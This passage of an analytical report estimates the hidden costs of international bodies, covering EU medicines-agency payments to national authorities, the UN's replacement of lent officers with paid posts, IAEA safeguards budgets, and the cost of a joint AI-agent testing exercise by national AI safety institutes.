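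The Commission could not fully analyse the other activities, so it aimed to keep yearly-fee payments at a stable share of national income and checked that the result stayed below the total costs declared. It acknowledged that this meant accepting some costs a complete analysis might have excluded, and relied on later monitoring to correct them.

Governments and the European Parliament then agreed to raise the payments to national authorities again. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Medicines Agency* reports that the increase was meant to cover the full cost of the work and help authorities keep qualified staff. The agreement became *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024), which was still in force in May 2026.

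The regulation is meant to keep the cost data current. Its recitals, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, call for a transparent system for monitoring costs. The agency must review and combine the information it receives and use it in a special report. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2025) corrected the provision that sets out this duty. Any revision of fees or payments should take account of the full cost of national authorities' services, according to the summary on Parltrack, which follows EU legislation.

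The regulation also provides for inflation adjustments. The amounts already included inflation of 5.9% for 2023 and 1.2% for 2024, and the first adjustment was to correct these figures once the final rates were known. These adjustments account for changes in prices but not for changes in the work. If assessing a new medicine takes a fifth longer than it did in 2016, only new time records or comparable evidence will show it.

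### How far to trust the hours

Reported times for the same procedure varied widely, even within one authority. RAND Europe looked for patterns in the extreme values and compared them with a 2009 pilot exercise. It found no authority that consistently took longer than the others, so it kept the extreme values, reasoning that some applications are harder. This seems reasonable for human medicines, but veterinary procedures were so rare that a reliable sample would have taken several more years to collect.

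RAND Europe could check the number of paid procedures against the agency's purchase orders, but it had no such check for unpaid roles and no independent check on the hours recorded for either. It was also unclear how authorities had recorded time spent commenting on another country's assessment.

The authorities all knew that these hours would inform the fees, which would normally give them a reason to exaggerate. Averaging weakens that incentive for a single authority. If 29 authorities count equally and one overstates its hours by 20%, the average rises by only 0.7%, and the other 28 share the benefit. But if all of them overstate by 20%, the average rises by 20% and no single authority looks unusual, so the search for extreme values cannot rule out a shared tendency to overstate hours.

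Authorities are probably more tempted to exaggerate when they declare costs, because they can choose how much of their overheads and general work to assign to the agency. The increase from €135.0 million to €167.7 million is consistent with this, but authorities may instead have been describing real work that the recording exercise had missed.

They had a lot at stake in the negotiations. A paper in the files of the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, argued for higher payments. It used 2022 costs that "a significant number" of authorities had supplied "in a very short time". It also included a request for a new payment for leading work on the safety committee, but gave no data for this. France supported a German proposal to stop later amendments from reducing the national share of fees, according to comments in the Council's files.

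An hour of work also costs much more in some countries than in others, because pay differs. The Commission considered adjusting payments by country, using coefficients of 51 for Bulgaria, 100 for Belgium and 133 for Denmark. Work paid at €10,000 in Belgium would then be paid at about €5,100 in Bulgaria and €13,300 in Denmark. The EU's chemicals agency makes this kind of adjustment, but the medicines regulation sets a single amount for each type of fee, whichever country does the work, according to the copy of its recitals on Lexaris.

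Paying all authorities a single amount is simple and rewards efficiency, but it can fail to cover the costs of authorities in expensive countries. When the evaluation modelled payments at average cost, ten of the 29 authorities did not cover their procedural costs. For measuring cost rather than setting payments, it is better to multiply each country's hours by its own hourly cost and add up the results.

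### What a body without fee income could copy

A body without fee income can still record hours for a few months. If 100 IPBES authors each spent ten minutes a week on a diary for six months, they would spend about 430 hours in total, or a quarter of one person's working year. The drafting workload is uneven, so the six months would need to include both a busy period and a quiet one.

Records of the FATF's country evaluations should have separate entries for the written submission, the visit and the follow-up. Finance ministries already know what their staff cost, so they would need to add only the hours. Collecting employers' accounts would be impractical for scientists spread across hundreds of universities. Multiplying their hours by published salaries, with an allowance for overheads, would be good enough.

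A network body would also have to choose which activities to time. The agency measured its procedures carefully, but the largest dispute was over work that fell outside them. Recording the time spent on general tasks, such as training, guidelines and comments on other people's drafts, for a short period would probably have been more useful than timing the work on minor changes to medicines more precisely.

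Contributors who receive no share of fees have less reason to inflate their hours but also less reason to return the form. Seventeen of the 47 medicines authorities did not answer the cost survey, even though the agency pays for much of their work. A body that relies on volunteers should expect a lower response rate and check how much of the work the respondents did. For a report, it could compare the returned diaries with the list of chapter authors and follow up first with the coordinating authors, who probably give the most time.

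## The United Nations, which replaced free national officers with paid posts

National medicines authorities had to record their hours for months to find out what their work for the EU agency cost. At the United Nations (UN), a political decision produced more direct evidence. In the 1990s, governments lent officers to the UN free of charge, mostly to the department that runs its peacekeeping missions. In 1997 the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, told the UN's Secretariat to phase out most of these officers. The UN then had to work out what their work would cost and decide how much of it to pay for.

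### How the peacekeeping department came to depend on lent officers

The UN calls people lent to it without charge "gratis personnel". Type I covers interns, associate experts and a few other groups that have their own rules. The dispute was about type II personnel, whom individual managers had accepted through looser arrangements, such as an exchange of letters with a government.

The peacekeeping department dates from about 1992, and yearly spending on missions soon passed $3 billion. Delegates quoted in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 64th meeting* (1998) said the UN's budget advisers, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, had concluded that managers took officers lent by governments mainly because they had too few staff. In March 1997 the European Union's representative told the United Nations that several Assembly resolutions had encouraged the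 practice.

At the end of September 1997 the department had 133 lent officers. A year later it still had 100, compared with 294 staff of its own, 116 of them in professional grades. These figures come from the Secretary-General's annual report, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (United Nations, 1998). The 100 officers came from 27 countries. The United States lent 11; Brazil, France and Italy lent eight each; and Sweden and the United Kingdom lent seven each. African countries lent two officers in total.

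Many of them did routine work that the department would need for as long as it ran missions. Ten were duty officers in its round-the-clock situation centre and nine processed claims. Forty-three had been there for two years or more.

The totals for the whole UN are less reliable. The same report shows type II personnel falling by 55% in a year, from 295 to 134. But 82 of the 161 people dropped from the count were at the humanitarian relief office, and an earlier paper had left out 80 members of a disaster team who worked only when needed. That paper also announced that the office's lent staff would become type I, so about half of the reported fall was probably a change of category. The type I table for September 1998 shows no matching increase, so these people may have dropped out of both counts. One delegate complained in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon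 as possible* that "we are given different figures at different times."

### How 134 officers became 54 additional posts

The Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote on 15 September 1997. According to the official summary in the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the Secretary-General could now accept type II personnel only for very specialised work in which the UN had no expertise, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate while the Assembly decided on funding. He was not to seek lent officers for financial reasons, and he had to phase out everyone who fell outside the two exceptions.

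The United Nations' first plan, *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), gave the peacekeeping department until the end of 1999 to phase out these staff, because a sudden withdrawal would have seriously damaged its work. The Secretariat later offered to finish by December 1998 if it received enough paid posts. The General Assembly set a deadline of 28 February 1999.

According to the advisory committee's report, *Support account for peacekeeping operations* (United Nations, 1998), the Secretariat asked for 106 posts to replace 134 officers. (The UN-wide total for September 1998 was also 134, by coincidence.) The money would come from the support account, a budget for headquarters work that the UN divides among its missions. The account already funded 346 posts, and adding the 106 and removing three that were moving to another budget would have brought the total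 to 449.

In June 1998 the Assembly approved the conversions but capped the account at 400 posts, according to the summary of its resolution, the United Nations' *Support account for peacekeeping operations*. The account therefore gained 54 posts, and the Secretariat had to cover the rest of the officers' work with vacant posts or staff taken from other work.

That September the advisory committee reviewed the request post by post. It backed 42 of the 106 as additional posts, wanted the Secretariat to cover another 18 by moving existing staff, and rejected 46. The Assembly kept the cap of 400, and the Secretary-General requested only 406 posts for the following year.

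### The cost per officer

The Secretary-General had originally requested $39.4 million for the support account in 1998–99. This included only half the cost of the 123 net additional posts he wanted (the 106 conversions plus 20 new posts, minus the three), presumably because recruitment would take time. At full cost, the request would have been $45.3 million. The difference gives an average price:

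($45.3m − $39.4m) × 2 ÷ 123 = about $96,000 per post per year

If "full cost" still allowed for the 5% vacancy rate that the budget used for existing posts, each post would cost about $106,000 a year. The advisory committee had also recommended an interim $2 million for 38 posts, or about $105,000 a year each if that sum covered half a year. A P-4 post, for an experienced professional, cost $123,400. About half of the 106 posts were one grade lower and 14 were for clerical and other support staff, so an average of around $100,000 is plausible.

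The UN had also valued the officers while they were still free. In May 1997 a speaker in the Fifth Committee, where member states negotiate the budget, put the value of the officers working under the support account at $14.9 million, according to a press release (United Nations, 1997). The table compares this with the cost of different numbers of paid posts at $96,000 each.

| Measure | Number | Cost per year | Cost per officer replaced |
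|---|---|---|---|
| UN's value for the lent officers, 1997 | 134 officers | $14.9m | $111,000 |
| One paid post for every officer | 134 posts | $12.9m | $96,000 |
| Posts requested | 106 posts | $10.2m | $76,000 |
| Net increase under the Assembly's cap | 54 posts | $5.2m | $39,000 |
| Additional posts the advisory committee backed | 42 posts | $4.0m | $30,000 |

The $111,000 is the least reliable figure in the last column. The number of lent officers across the UN fell during 1997, so the $14.9 million may have covered more than 134 people.

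Replacement cost therefore depends on how much of the donated work a body chooses to buy. Replacing every officer with a paid post would have cost $12.9 million a year, fairly close to the UN's own valuation. The department's managers thought $10.2 million of posts would be enough, nearly a third of the previous year's support account, and member states agreed to roughly half of the $10.2 million.

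The net increase slightly understates what they bought, because the account also had 30 vacant posts in the spring of 1998. Filling all of those too would have put 84 more people on the payroll, at a cost of about $8 million, but that was unlikely because 6% or 7% of the posts were usually vacant.

The budget itself rose by even less. The Assembly approved $34.4 million for 1998–99, $2 million more than the year before, and the United Nations requested $36.1 million for 1999–2000. If the lent officers were worth $14.9 million in 1997–98, adding them to that year's $32.4 million budget gives a body-level cost of $47.3 million. Two years later, with the officers gone, the headline budget would have been 11% higher but the body-level cost about 24% lower. By contrast, when WMO began charging the IPCC for services it had provided free, only the headline budget could be expected to change.

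The officers had never been entirely free to the UN, because they needed desks, telephones, medical services and secretaries. In the peacekeeping department, this support added about 18% to the officers' own cost, according to a separate March 1998 report, the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998). On $14.9 million, that comes to $2.7 million a year. The UN's standard charge to donors was 13%, so even if every government paid it, the UN still had to cover about $0.7 million. These costs were already somewhere in its budgets, so adding them to the value of the officers would count them twice.

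### Why the price is better evidence than the number of posts

IPBES and the IPCC can only estimate what their authors' time would cost to replace. To replace its free officers with paid staff, the UN had to list the posts it needed by grade and function, defend the list before a sceptical committee and find the money. In a few cases it hired the same people. At its tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the Secretary-General waived a rule that barred lent staff from UN posts for six months after they left. Of the 17 people covered by these waivers, 12 had accepted paid jobs by November 1998 and three had declined.

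The number of posts is harder to interpret, because the work was shrinking at the same time. Spending on missions had fallen from more than $3 billion to about $1 billion, and the department's movement unit transported 280,000 people in 1995 but 50,000 in 1997. Officials replied that the number of missions had hardly changed and that a small mission could need as much help from headquarters as a large one. They had a point, but several governments doubted that cutting spending by two-thirds had made no difference. Some of the 46 rejected posts would probably have disappeared even if governments had kept providing the officers for free.

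The advisory committee may have rejected other posts because of poor paperwork. It complained repeatedly that the Secretariat had not supplied workload figures or answered its questions. Yet it approved two finance posts without the justification it had requested, because it believed the finance service was understaffed. Its 42 approvals therefore reflect what officials could document and what the committee already thought, as well as what the department needed.

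The paid posts also differed somewhat from the old positions. When the Secretariat graded the new jobs, it lowered several of them and decided that two were no longer necessary. Three of the 106 posts had belonged to lent staff who administered the other lent and seconded military staff, and much of that work would disappear when the officers left. The committee wanted to cover 18 posts by moving staff. The work those people stopped doing was an opportunity cost, which does not appear in any budget.

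The $96,000 per post is therefore more useful than the number of posts for pricing donated staff elsewhere, though it needs adjusting for inflation and grade. The fall from 134 officers to 54 additional posts supports the earlier suspicion that a body will buy less work than it accepted for free, but the workload was also falling, so it is impossible to say how much less.

### Expertise and influence

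Governments that wanted a slower phase-out stressed the officers' skills. Canada, Australia and New Zealand wanted replacements in place before anyone left. The European Union argued that serving military and police officers gave the department skills it would otherwise lack, and that a badly managed handover could endanger troops in the field. The American delegate warned strongly against moving too quickly, according to the United Nations (1998). The department also had to deploy people quickly at times. When the UN had 19 days to set up a headquarters in the Central African Republic, the department sent many of its own staff, and their normal work waited for several weeks.

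Developing countries spoke most about who controlled the officers. Uganda's delegate pointed out that the officers were loyal to their governments, which could recall them at any time. He called it a false saving to use them for work that staff should do. Few governments from poorer regions could afford to lend officers, so those regions were less represented in the department. Of the 100 officers there in September 1998, 13 came from Latin America and Africa.

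Countries that send troops to a UN mission can claim money from the UN for the equipment they bring, and the clearest conflict of interest was in the unit that checked these claims. In 1997–98 the unit had 14 positions for lent officers and eight paid posts, so people paid by national governments were helping to decide what the UN owed national governments. No one in the debate accused an officer of favouring his own country, but the advisory committee expressed serious concern that lent officers did most of the unit's work. It recommended four paid professional posts there, even though it expected new procedures to reduce the workload.

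Free labour also hid how many people the department needed. Pakistan's delegate argued in October 1997 that member states could not judge cuts in UN staff without looking at the use of lent personnel, according to a United Nations press release (1997). The American delegate, who wanted a careful phase-out, also complained that no single staffing table or budget covered everyone who supported peacekeeping.

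Paid posts did not fully resolve the question of loyalty. About 36 of the 106 posts required officers in active military or police service, who would normally return to their own forces afterwards. Their governments would still control their next promotion, even though the UN paid their salaries.

### What the UN must now disclose

UN guidance in *gratis personnel type ii* still has the two exceptions from 1997, though it now refers to expertise that is "not readily available", a slightly looser test. Resolution 51/243 also holds lent personnel to the same obligations as staff, including the UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments, and requires a transparent selection that draws on as many countries as possible. Under the guidelines proposed after the resolution, lent personnel may not supervise staff, and the first loan for specialised work can last up to a year, according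 to a press release from the United Nations (1998).

The resolution requires budgets to show the full cost of all the staff the UN needs. A lent specialist is meant to fill a post that the budget already funds. If the budget includes $100,000 for a post and a government lends a specialist to fill it for free, the specialist's value is already in the budget but not in actual spending. An analyst should therefore add that value only to the spending figure.

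The UN discloses lent personnel mainly by counting them. A 2003 resolution, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, requires a report every two years on their nationality, length of service, department and functions. The first report, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (2005), covered 2003 and 2004 and showed that the numbers of both types had risen. It counted everyone who had served during each year, so some of the increase may come from the counting method. The UN was still reporting on gratis personnel in 2018, in *Composition of the Secretariat* (2018), which also covered retired staff and consultants.

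The monetary value of lent officers is harder to find, because the UN's accounts follow IPSAS and so do not have to include free services. For 2022–23 the United Nations reported $0.6 million of budgeted in-kind contributions to peacekeeping, alongside $6.4 billion of other spending. The in-kind figure is a single line that does not separate staff from other contributions. An analyst valuing lent officers would do better to start with the personnel reports, convert the lengths of service into full-time equivalents and multiply by the UN's standard cost for a post of similar grade.

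## The IAEA safeguards budget and the costs that states bear beside it

Like the UN after 1997, the IAEA does not depend on governments' gifts for its core work. It pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from mandatory contributions from all member states, because it cannot count on voluntary money.

IAEA inspectors carry out safeguards, the checks that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares the uranium and plutonium it holds. Inspectors visit the plants, count the containers, measure the material inside some of them and compare the results with the plant's records. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits, and laboratories analyse samples for traces of undeclared work. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities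 and other locations. In 2023 inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to NEI Magazine.

### Finding the inspectorate inside the agency

The IAEA also promotes nuclear power, supports cancer treatment and sets safety standards, so its total budget is much larger than the cost of its inspections. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) contains several totals that are easy to confuse.

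| Planned for 2026 | Millions of euros | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | 758.9 | Whole agency, including development aid and activities without secure funding |
| Regular budget | 442.1 | Whole agency |
| Nuclear verification, all requirements | 223.7 | Safeguards, including €51.3m that the IAEA still has to raise |
| Nuclear verification, regular budget | 172.4 | Safeguards |

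The last line is the inspectorate's headline budget. Using the whole regular budget would overstate it by a factor of 2.6. *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (IAEA, 2025) explains that the IAEA needs the separate figure to bill its members because some countries still pay a reduced share of the safeguards costs.

The €172.4 million includes €13.5 million for shared services but leaves out most of the agency's management and administration, which is in a separate programme that costs €94.6 million a year. Dividing that sum among the other five programmes in proportion to their size would add about €47 million to safeguards. The totals for the FSB and the FATF already include administration, so they don't need this adjustment.

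Inspectors' time in the field accounts for a small part of the cost. If each calendar day counts as a working day, 14,000 days in the field equal 64 working years. The three divisions that each inspect and evaluate a group of countries have a combined budget of €68.6 million. Another €25.0 million goes to equipment, €18.2 million to information technology, €14.4 million to analysing information and €12.6 million to laboratory services. Multiplying the number of inspectors by a salary would therefore miss more than half of the inspectorate's cost.

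The budget is also a plan, and actual spending may be lower. The IAEA proposed a 3.8% increase for 2026 to keep up with prices, but member states agreed to no increase. G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, noted that the draft update for 2027 again includes none. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that the Director General warned in June 2026 that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and it urges members to pay what they owe. As with the IPCC, the year's accounts will be a better guide to cost than the approved budget.

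### What governments give directly

The most useful source on donations is GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), which covers 2022. That year, safeguards received $160.6 million from the regular budget and a further 17%, or $27.4 million, in voluntary cash.

This cash paid the salaries of 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers. A cost-free expert is a specialist whom a government pays for, fully or partly, because the IAEA lacks the skill or the money. Adding these 59 people's salaries to the cash would count them twice. But the salaries of other cost-free experts may need to be added, because the IAEA's revenue leaves out some of their services. An analyst has to find out whether the donor sent the IAEA money for an expert's salary or paid the expert directly.

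The IAEA may not use voluntary contributions for inspections, but they still help fund politically important work. In a 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA put the cost of its additional monitoring there at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. It had pledges to cover one part of this work only until the end of January 2026. The contributions may have paid for equipment or analysis while the regular budget paid the inspectors, but the report's total does not separate these items. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA told its board that the conflict in Iran and the Gulf was damaging the safeguards system, so the 2026 cost may be quite different.

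Governments also provide goods and services through member state support programmes. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had one. The IAEA sends them specific requests, such as assessing a new kind of tracking tag. Germany's programme trains IAEA inspectors to inspect uranium enrichment plants. GAO counted 410 active tasks in 2022. The United States had accepted 105 of them, the European Commission 35, France 29 and China three.

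The IAEA records the number and type of these tasks but not their total value, and only some donors estimate what their help costs. The United States estimates that it gave $13.1 million in kind for safeguards in 2022, alongside $17.6 million in cash.

The American figures allow two rough estimates of what other donors gave in kind. If they gave in-kind help in the same proportion to cash as the United States did, they gave $7.3 million in kind on top of their $9.8 million in cash. This is probably too low, because some countries give no cash. If each of their 305 tasks cost as much as the average American one, about $125,000, they gave $38.1 million in kind. That may be too high, because the American total includes laboratory work beyond the individual tasks. Together, these estimates put in-kind support from all donors, including the United States, at $20–51 million a year.

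### Laboratories and a nearly free headquarters

The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna but also sends samples to national ones. The United States spent $4.5 million in 2022 analysing environmental samples at American laboratories. That is about a third of what the IAEA budgets for all its own analytical services in 2026. Two Australian laboratories also analyse samples as a contribution in kind. These costs are already part of the $20–51 million, so they should not be listed separately.

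The number of samples rose by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, and the IAEA plans to rely more on the national laboratories. If those laboratories analyse more samples for free while the IAEA's own laboratory budget stays flat, the total cost of safeguards will rise but the headline budget figure will not change.

Austria lets the Vienna International Centre to the IAEA and other UN organisations for a symbolic rent. The IAEA still pays its share of the complex's running costs, and its 2026 budget includes €36.1 million for these common services across the whole agency. The budget does not include the market rent the IAEA would otherwise pay. For illustration, a safeguards department of 900 people with 20 square metres each would pay $4.5 million a year at an annual rent of $250 per square metre. Even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the error would matter less than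 the uncertainty about in-kind support.

The IAEA's accounts follow the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS), whose new lease rule may bring this rent into the agency's reported spending from 2027. An analyst should check whether the rent is already included before adding it.

### Research that starts at home

Member states decided long ago that the IAEA should carry out safeguards and leave most of the research to them. The United States set up the first support programme in 1977 partly for this reason. Much of the development cost therefore does not appear in the IAEA's budget, and some of it is not recorded among voluntary contributions either.

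In 2007 the IAEA proposed an automatic system for checking uranium cylinders at enrichment plants. Two American national laboratories developed ways to analyse the measurements, using their own research funds and money from a government nonproliferation office. The IAEA formally requested a prototype only in 2013, after seeing the results, and received it in February 2022. The support programme's records would include the cost of building the prototype, but not the years of work that made it possible.

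The US energy department's nuclear security agency spent far more on such indirect help than the country gave the inspectorate directly.

| American money, 2022 | Millions of dollars | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the regular budget, whole agency | 105.0 | In the IAEA's budget |
| Voluntary cash for safeguards | 17.6 | In the $27.4m of gifts |
| In-kind support for safeguards | 13.1 | Outside the budget |
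| Domestic programmes that help indirectly | 103.4 | Outside the budget |

Someone who added all four lines to the IAEA's budget would count $122.6 million twice.

GAO itemizes only $53.1 million of the $103.4 million: $25.9 million for nearly finished technology, $14.1 million for training and other outreach abroad, $9.9 million for earlier research, and $3.2 million for helping reactor companies plan for inspections. All four are clearly connected to safeguards, although the last also helps American companies sell reactors abroad. The rest may be equally relevant, but without a breakdown it belongs only in a high estimate.

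In 1998 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an earlier report with the same title, warned that limits on the regular budget would probably lead the IAEA to seek large voluntary contributions from the United States. By 2005 GAO was describing the agency as heavily dependent on them, and in 2022 American pledges equalled 64% of the voluntary cash for safeguards. If the United States withdrew that money, the inspectorate would lose specialists, equipment and training, even though the regular budget would stay the same.

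### The rule on who pays

Most of the remaining cost lies outside the IAEA because the agency's standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires each side to pay the expenses of its own responsibilities. The IAEA pays its inspectors, and the state pays for the officials and records that the inspectors need.

There are two exceptions for member states. The IAEA reimburses the state or company for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific IAEA request, if the agency agreed to do so beforehand. It also pays for any additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request. A country that signs the agreement without joining the IAEA must reimburse the agency's safeguards expenses in full.

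Little money changes hands as a result. In its 2026 budget, the IAEA expects €1.5 million in "amounts recoverable under safeguards agreements", less than 1% of the verification budget. A state's ordinary expenses never appear in the IAEA's accounts, so improving those accounts would not reveal them. Figures for these expenses have to come from national budgets and from the plants.

### The work that inspectors check

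The same agreement requires every state to run a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. Plant staff weigh and measure the material, record each movement and report to a national authority, which passes the information to the IAEA. The inspectors then check these accounts. The safeguards budget does not include the wages of the people who keep the nuclear records, just as an auditor's fee does not include the wages of a company's bookkeepers.

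The burden varies widely between countries. In 2022, 99 countries with only small quantities of nuclear material and no nuclear facilities were under a special protocol that suspends many of the usual requirements. For them, safeguards may take one official a few weeks a year. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant needs specialist staff at the site and in the national authority.

Some regions have their own inspectors in addition to the IAEA's. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gave the European Commission inspectors, who check civil nuclear material throughout the EU. Brazil and Argentina have a joint inspection agency. The IAEA works with these inspectorates, but their staff are paid from other budgets.

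Costing Euratom would mean adding inspectors' salaries and pensions to its spending on travel, instruments and laboratories. The European Commission's 35 tasks under its support programme for the IAEA are donations to the agency. Euratom's own inspections are a regional cost, because the Commission would have to carry them out under the treaty anyway.

The budgets of national authorities also need to be divided between safeguards and other work. A nuclear regulator may use the same inspectors to check reactor safety, protection against theft and material accounts. Counting its whole budget as a safeguards cost would be as misleading as counting the whole IAEA budget as an inspection cost. Time records like those the medicines authorities keep would be the fairest way to divide the regulator's budget.

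### How much of it safeguards cause

A nuclear plant would keep records of its nuclear material even if the IAEA did not exist. Its owner has paid for the fuel and wants to know where it is. Safety staff must prevent too much fissile material from collecting in one place, because that could start a chain reaction. The government wants to know quickly if someone has stolen any. Most of the cost of keeping these records is therefore probably not an additional cost of IAEA safeguards.

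International inspections cause some extra work. A plant may have to measure material more precisely than its safety rules require, prepare reports in the IAEA's format, interrupt operations for a stocktake, or leave room for cameras. According to GAO, reactor designers who ignore safeguards can face costly changes later. Someone also has to arrange access for the inspectors, accompany them and answer their questions, which wouldn't be necessary without the IAEA.

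Comparing the accounting hours at an American nuclear power plant with those at a similar plant in Canada or Japan would give a rough estimate of the extra work that safeguards require. The United States has nuclear weapons and is not subject to the same safeguards requirements as countries without them, but its plants still have to account for their material under domestic law. Domestic rules also differ between countries, so several pairs of plants would be better than one.

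For now, only an illustrative estimate is possible. The numbers of sites, states and inspection days in the table come from the IAEA and GAO, while the staffing levels and additional shares are assumptions. A year's work costs €80,000 in the low case and €130,000 in the high case, as in the FATF estimate.

| Work | Low assumption | Cost | High assumption | Cost | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
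| Hosting inspectors | 1 working day per inspector day | €5.1m | 3 working days per inspector day | €24.8m | 100% |
| Accounts at 1,300 sites | A quarter of a post each | €26.0m | One post each | €169.0m | 10–30% |
| National authorities | 2 posts in 89 states, 0.1 in the other 99 | €15.0m | 6 posts in 89 states, 0.5 in the other 99 | €75.9m | 30–60% |
| Regional inspectorates | 100 posts | €8.0m | 200 posts | €26.0m | 0–25% |
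| **Total** | | **€54.1m** | | **€295.7m** | |
| **Additional cost** | | **€12.2m** | | **€127.5m** | |

The additional cost is somewhere between 7% and 74% of the 2026 safeguards budget. Accounting at the sites is the largest item in the high case, even though at most 30% of it counts as additional in the table. Many of the 1,300 sites are small users of nuclear material, such as university laboratories, so one full post at each is probably too many. But a large reprocessing plant could need dozens of people.

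The regional share is low because Euratom has its own legal basis. Its treaty is older than the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom also inspects civil material in France, which has nuclear weapons. If the IAEA stopped operating, Euratom would continue and might need more inspectors, because it could no longer share the work.

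Many governments might never have created a nuclear authority without their safeguards agreement. This is plausible for small states with little material, where the additional share could be close to 100%. That would hardly change the total, because all 99 states with small quantities together account for about €6 million even in the high case. The possibility matters more for countries that built their regulator and their first reactor under international supervision, since nobody can say how strictly they would otherwise have accounted for their nuclear material.

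### The full cost of IAEA safeguards

The table below combines these estimates for 2022, the year with the best data on gifts. It uses the IAEA budget's rate of one euro to one dollar and is based on the assumption that safeguards used the same share of central administration in 2022 as in 2026.

| Millions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the regular budget | 160.6 | 160.6 |
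| Voluntary cash | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Share of central administration | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| In-kind support | 20.4 | 51.2 |
| Premises | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Body-level cost** | **257.4** | **288.2** |
| American research and outreach | 53.1 | 103.4 |
| Additional work by states, regions and plants | 12.2 | 127.5 |
| **System-wide cost** | **322.7** | **519.1** |

The body-level cost is 1.6 to 1.8 times the safeguards line in the regular budget, but much of the difference is money that the IAEA receives and spends itself, either from gifts or through its administrative programme. Including both brings the cash total to $232.5 million, and donated services and premises add only 11–24% to that. The IAEA's figures for the inspectorate's own work are therefore closer to the full cost than those of a body whose authors or assessors work for it without charge.

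The larger gap is in the work governments and companies do at home. The system-wide cost is 1.4 to 2.2 times the cash total, and the true figure could be higher because the research line covers only the United States. This domestic work is the largest uncertainty, as the assessed country's preparation is for the FATF, but nuclear operators have stronger reasons of their own to keep the records inspectors need.

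The IAEA could reduce part of the uncertainty at little expense. Its database already lists every support task, so it could ask each donor to enter the staff time and cost when a task ends. National authorities could record the hours that they and the plants spend on each inspection. Neither step would measure the cost of routine accounting at the plants. Estimating that would still require the comparison between countries with and without full safeguards.

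## International AI bodies that draw on national institutes and unpaid experts

International work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has few budget lines and no inspectorate like the IAEA's, whose inspections have a separate budget line. In late 2026 it relies partly on a network of government institutes that test AI models, a report on AI risks by outside researchers, and a scientific panel at the UN. National institutes, universities and companies supply most of the resources.

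### A network without a budget of its own

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The account describes the network's first joint guidance for evaluators but mentions no central staff or common budget.

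Members pay for the work through their own institutes. The American institute, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, hosted the San Diego meeting (NIST, 2026). The published sums are therefore national. Canada's 2024 federal budget, for example, set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute, but that figure doesn't show how much goes to joint work.

### What one joint test cost

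The network's third joint test, completed in July 2025, is the best evidence. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, but its institute had created the version of one benchmark that the others used. The test was the network's largest exercise up to that point, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. It covered AI agents, which are models that can plan a task and use software tools to carry it out.

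*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors. Singapore led tests of whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information, and the British institute led tests of hacking skills. The main tests used six anonymised models. Singapore's part used two as agents and two as "judges" that graded the agents' behaviour, and the hacking part used two openly available models. France and South Korea also ran variations with other models.

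Some of the labour can be estimated from the number of tasks. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 software tools into eight languages, producing about 2,300 translated items. At 10 to 30 minutes each, translating and checking them would take 384 to 1,152 hours. People then graded two agents on the 156 tasks in nine languages, and three institutes checked the English grades again. If each institute rechecked every English grade, there were 3,744 gradings in total, which would take 312 to 1,248 hours at 5 to 20 minutes each. Together, the two jobs would take roughly 0.4 to 1.4 working years.

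The judge models could not replace this labour. They disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and were more lenient for most languages. A future exercise that relied on them would be cheaper but miss some unsafe behaviour.

The remaining work included choosing tasks, writing tools, running the tests and analysing the results. The estimate below starts from the 70 contributors so that it covers all of this work. The high case allows 22 weeks, the time between the previous joint test in February 2025 and the publication of the results in July. The shares of time and the staff costs, which include employment costs, are assumptions. The estimate uses a working year of 44 weeks.

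| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Weeks | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Share of each person's time | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Working years | 1.6 | 5.1 | 14.0 |
| Cost of a working year | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Staff cost | $0.16m | $0.76m | $2.80m |
| Computing | $0.003m | $0.02m | $0.10m |
| **Total** | **$0.16m** | **$0.78m** | **$2.90m** |

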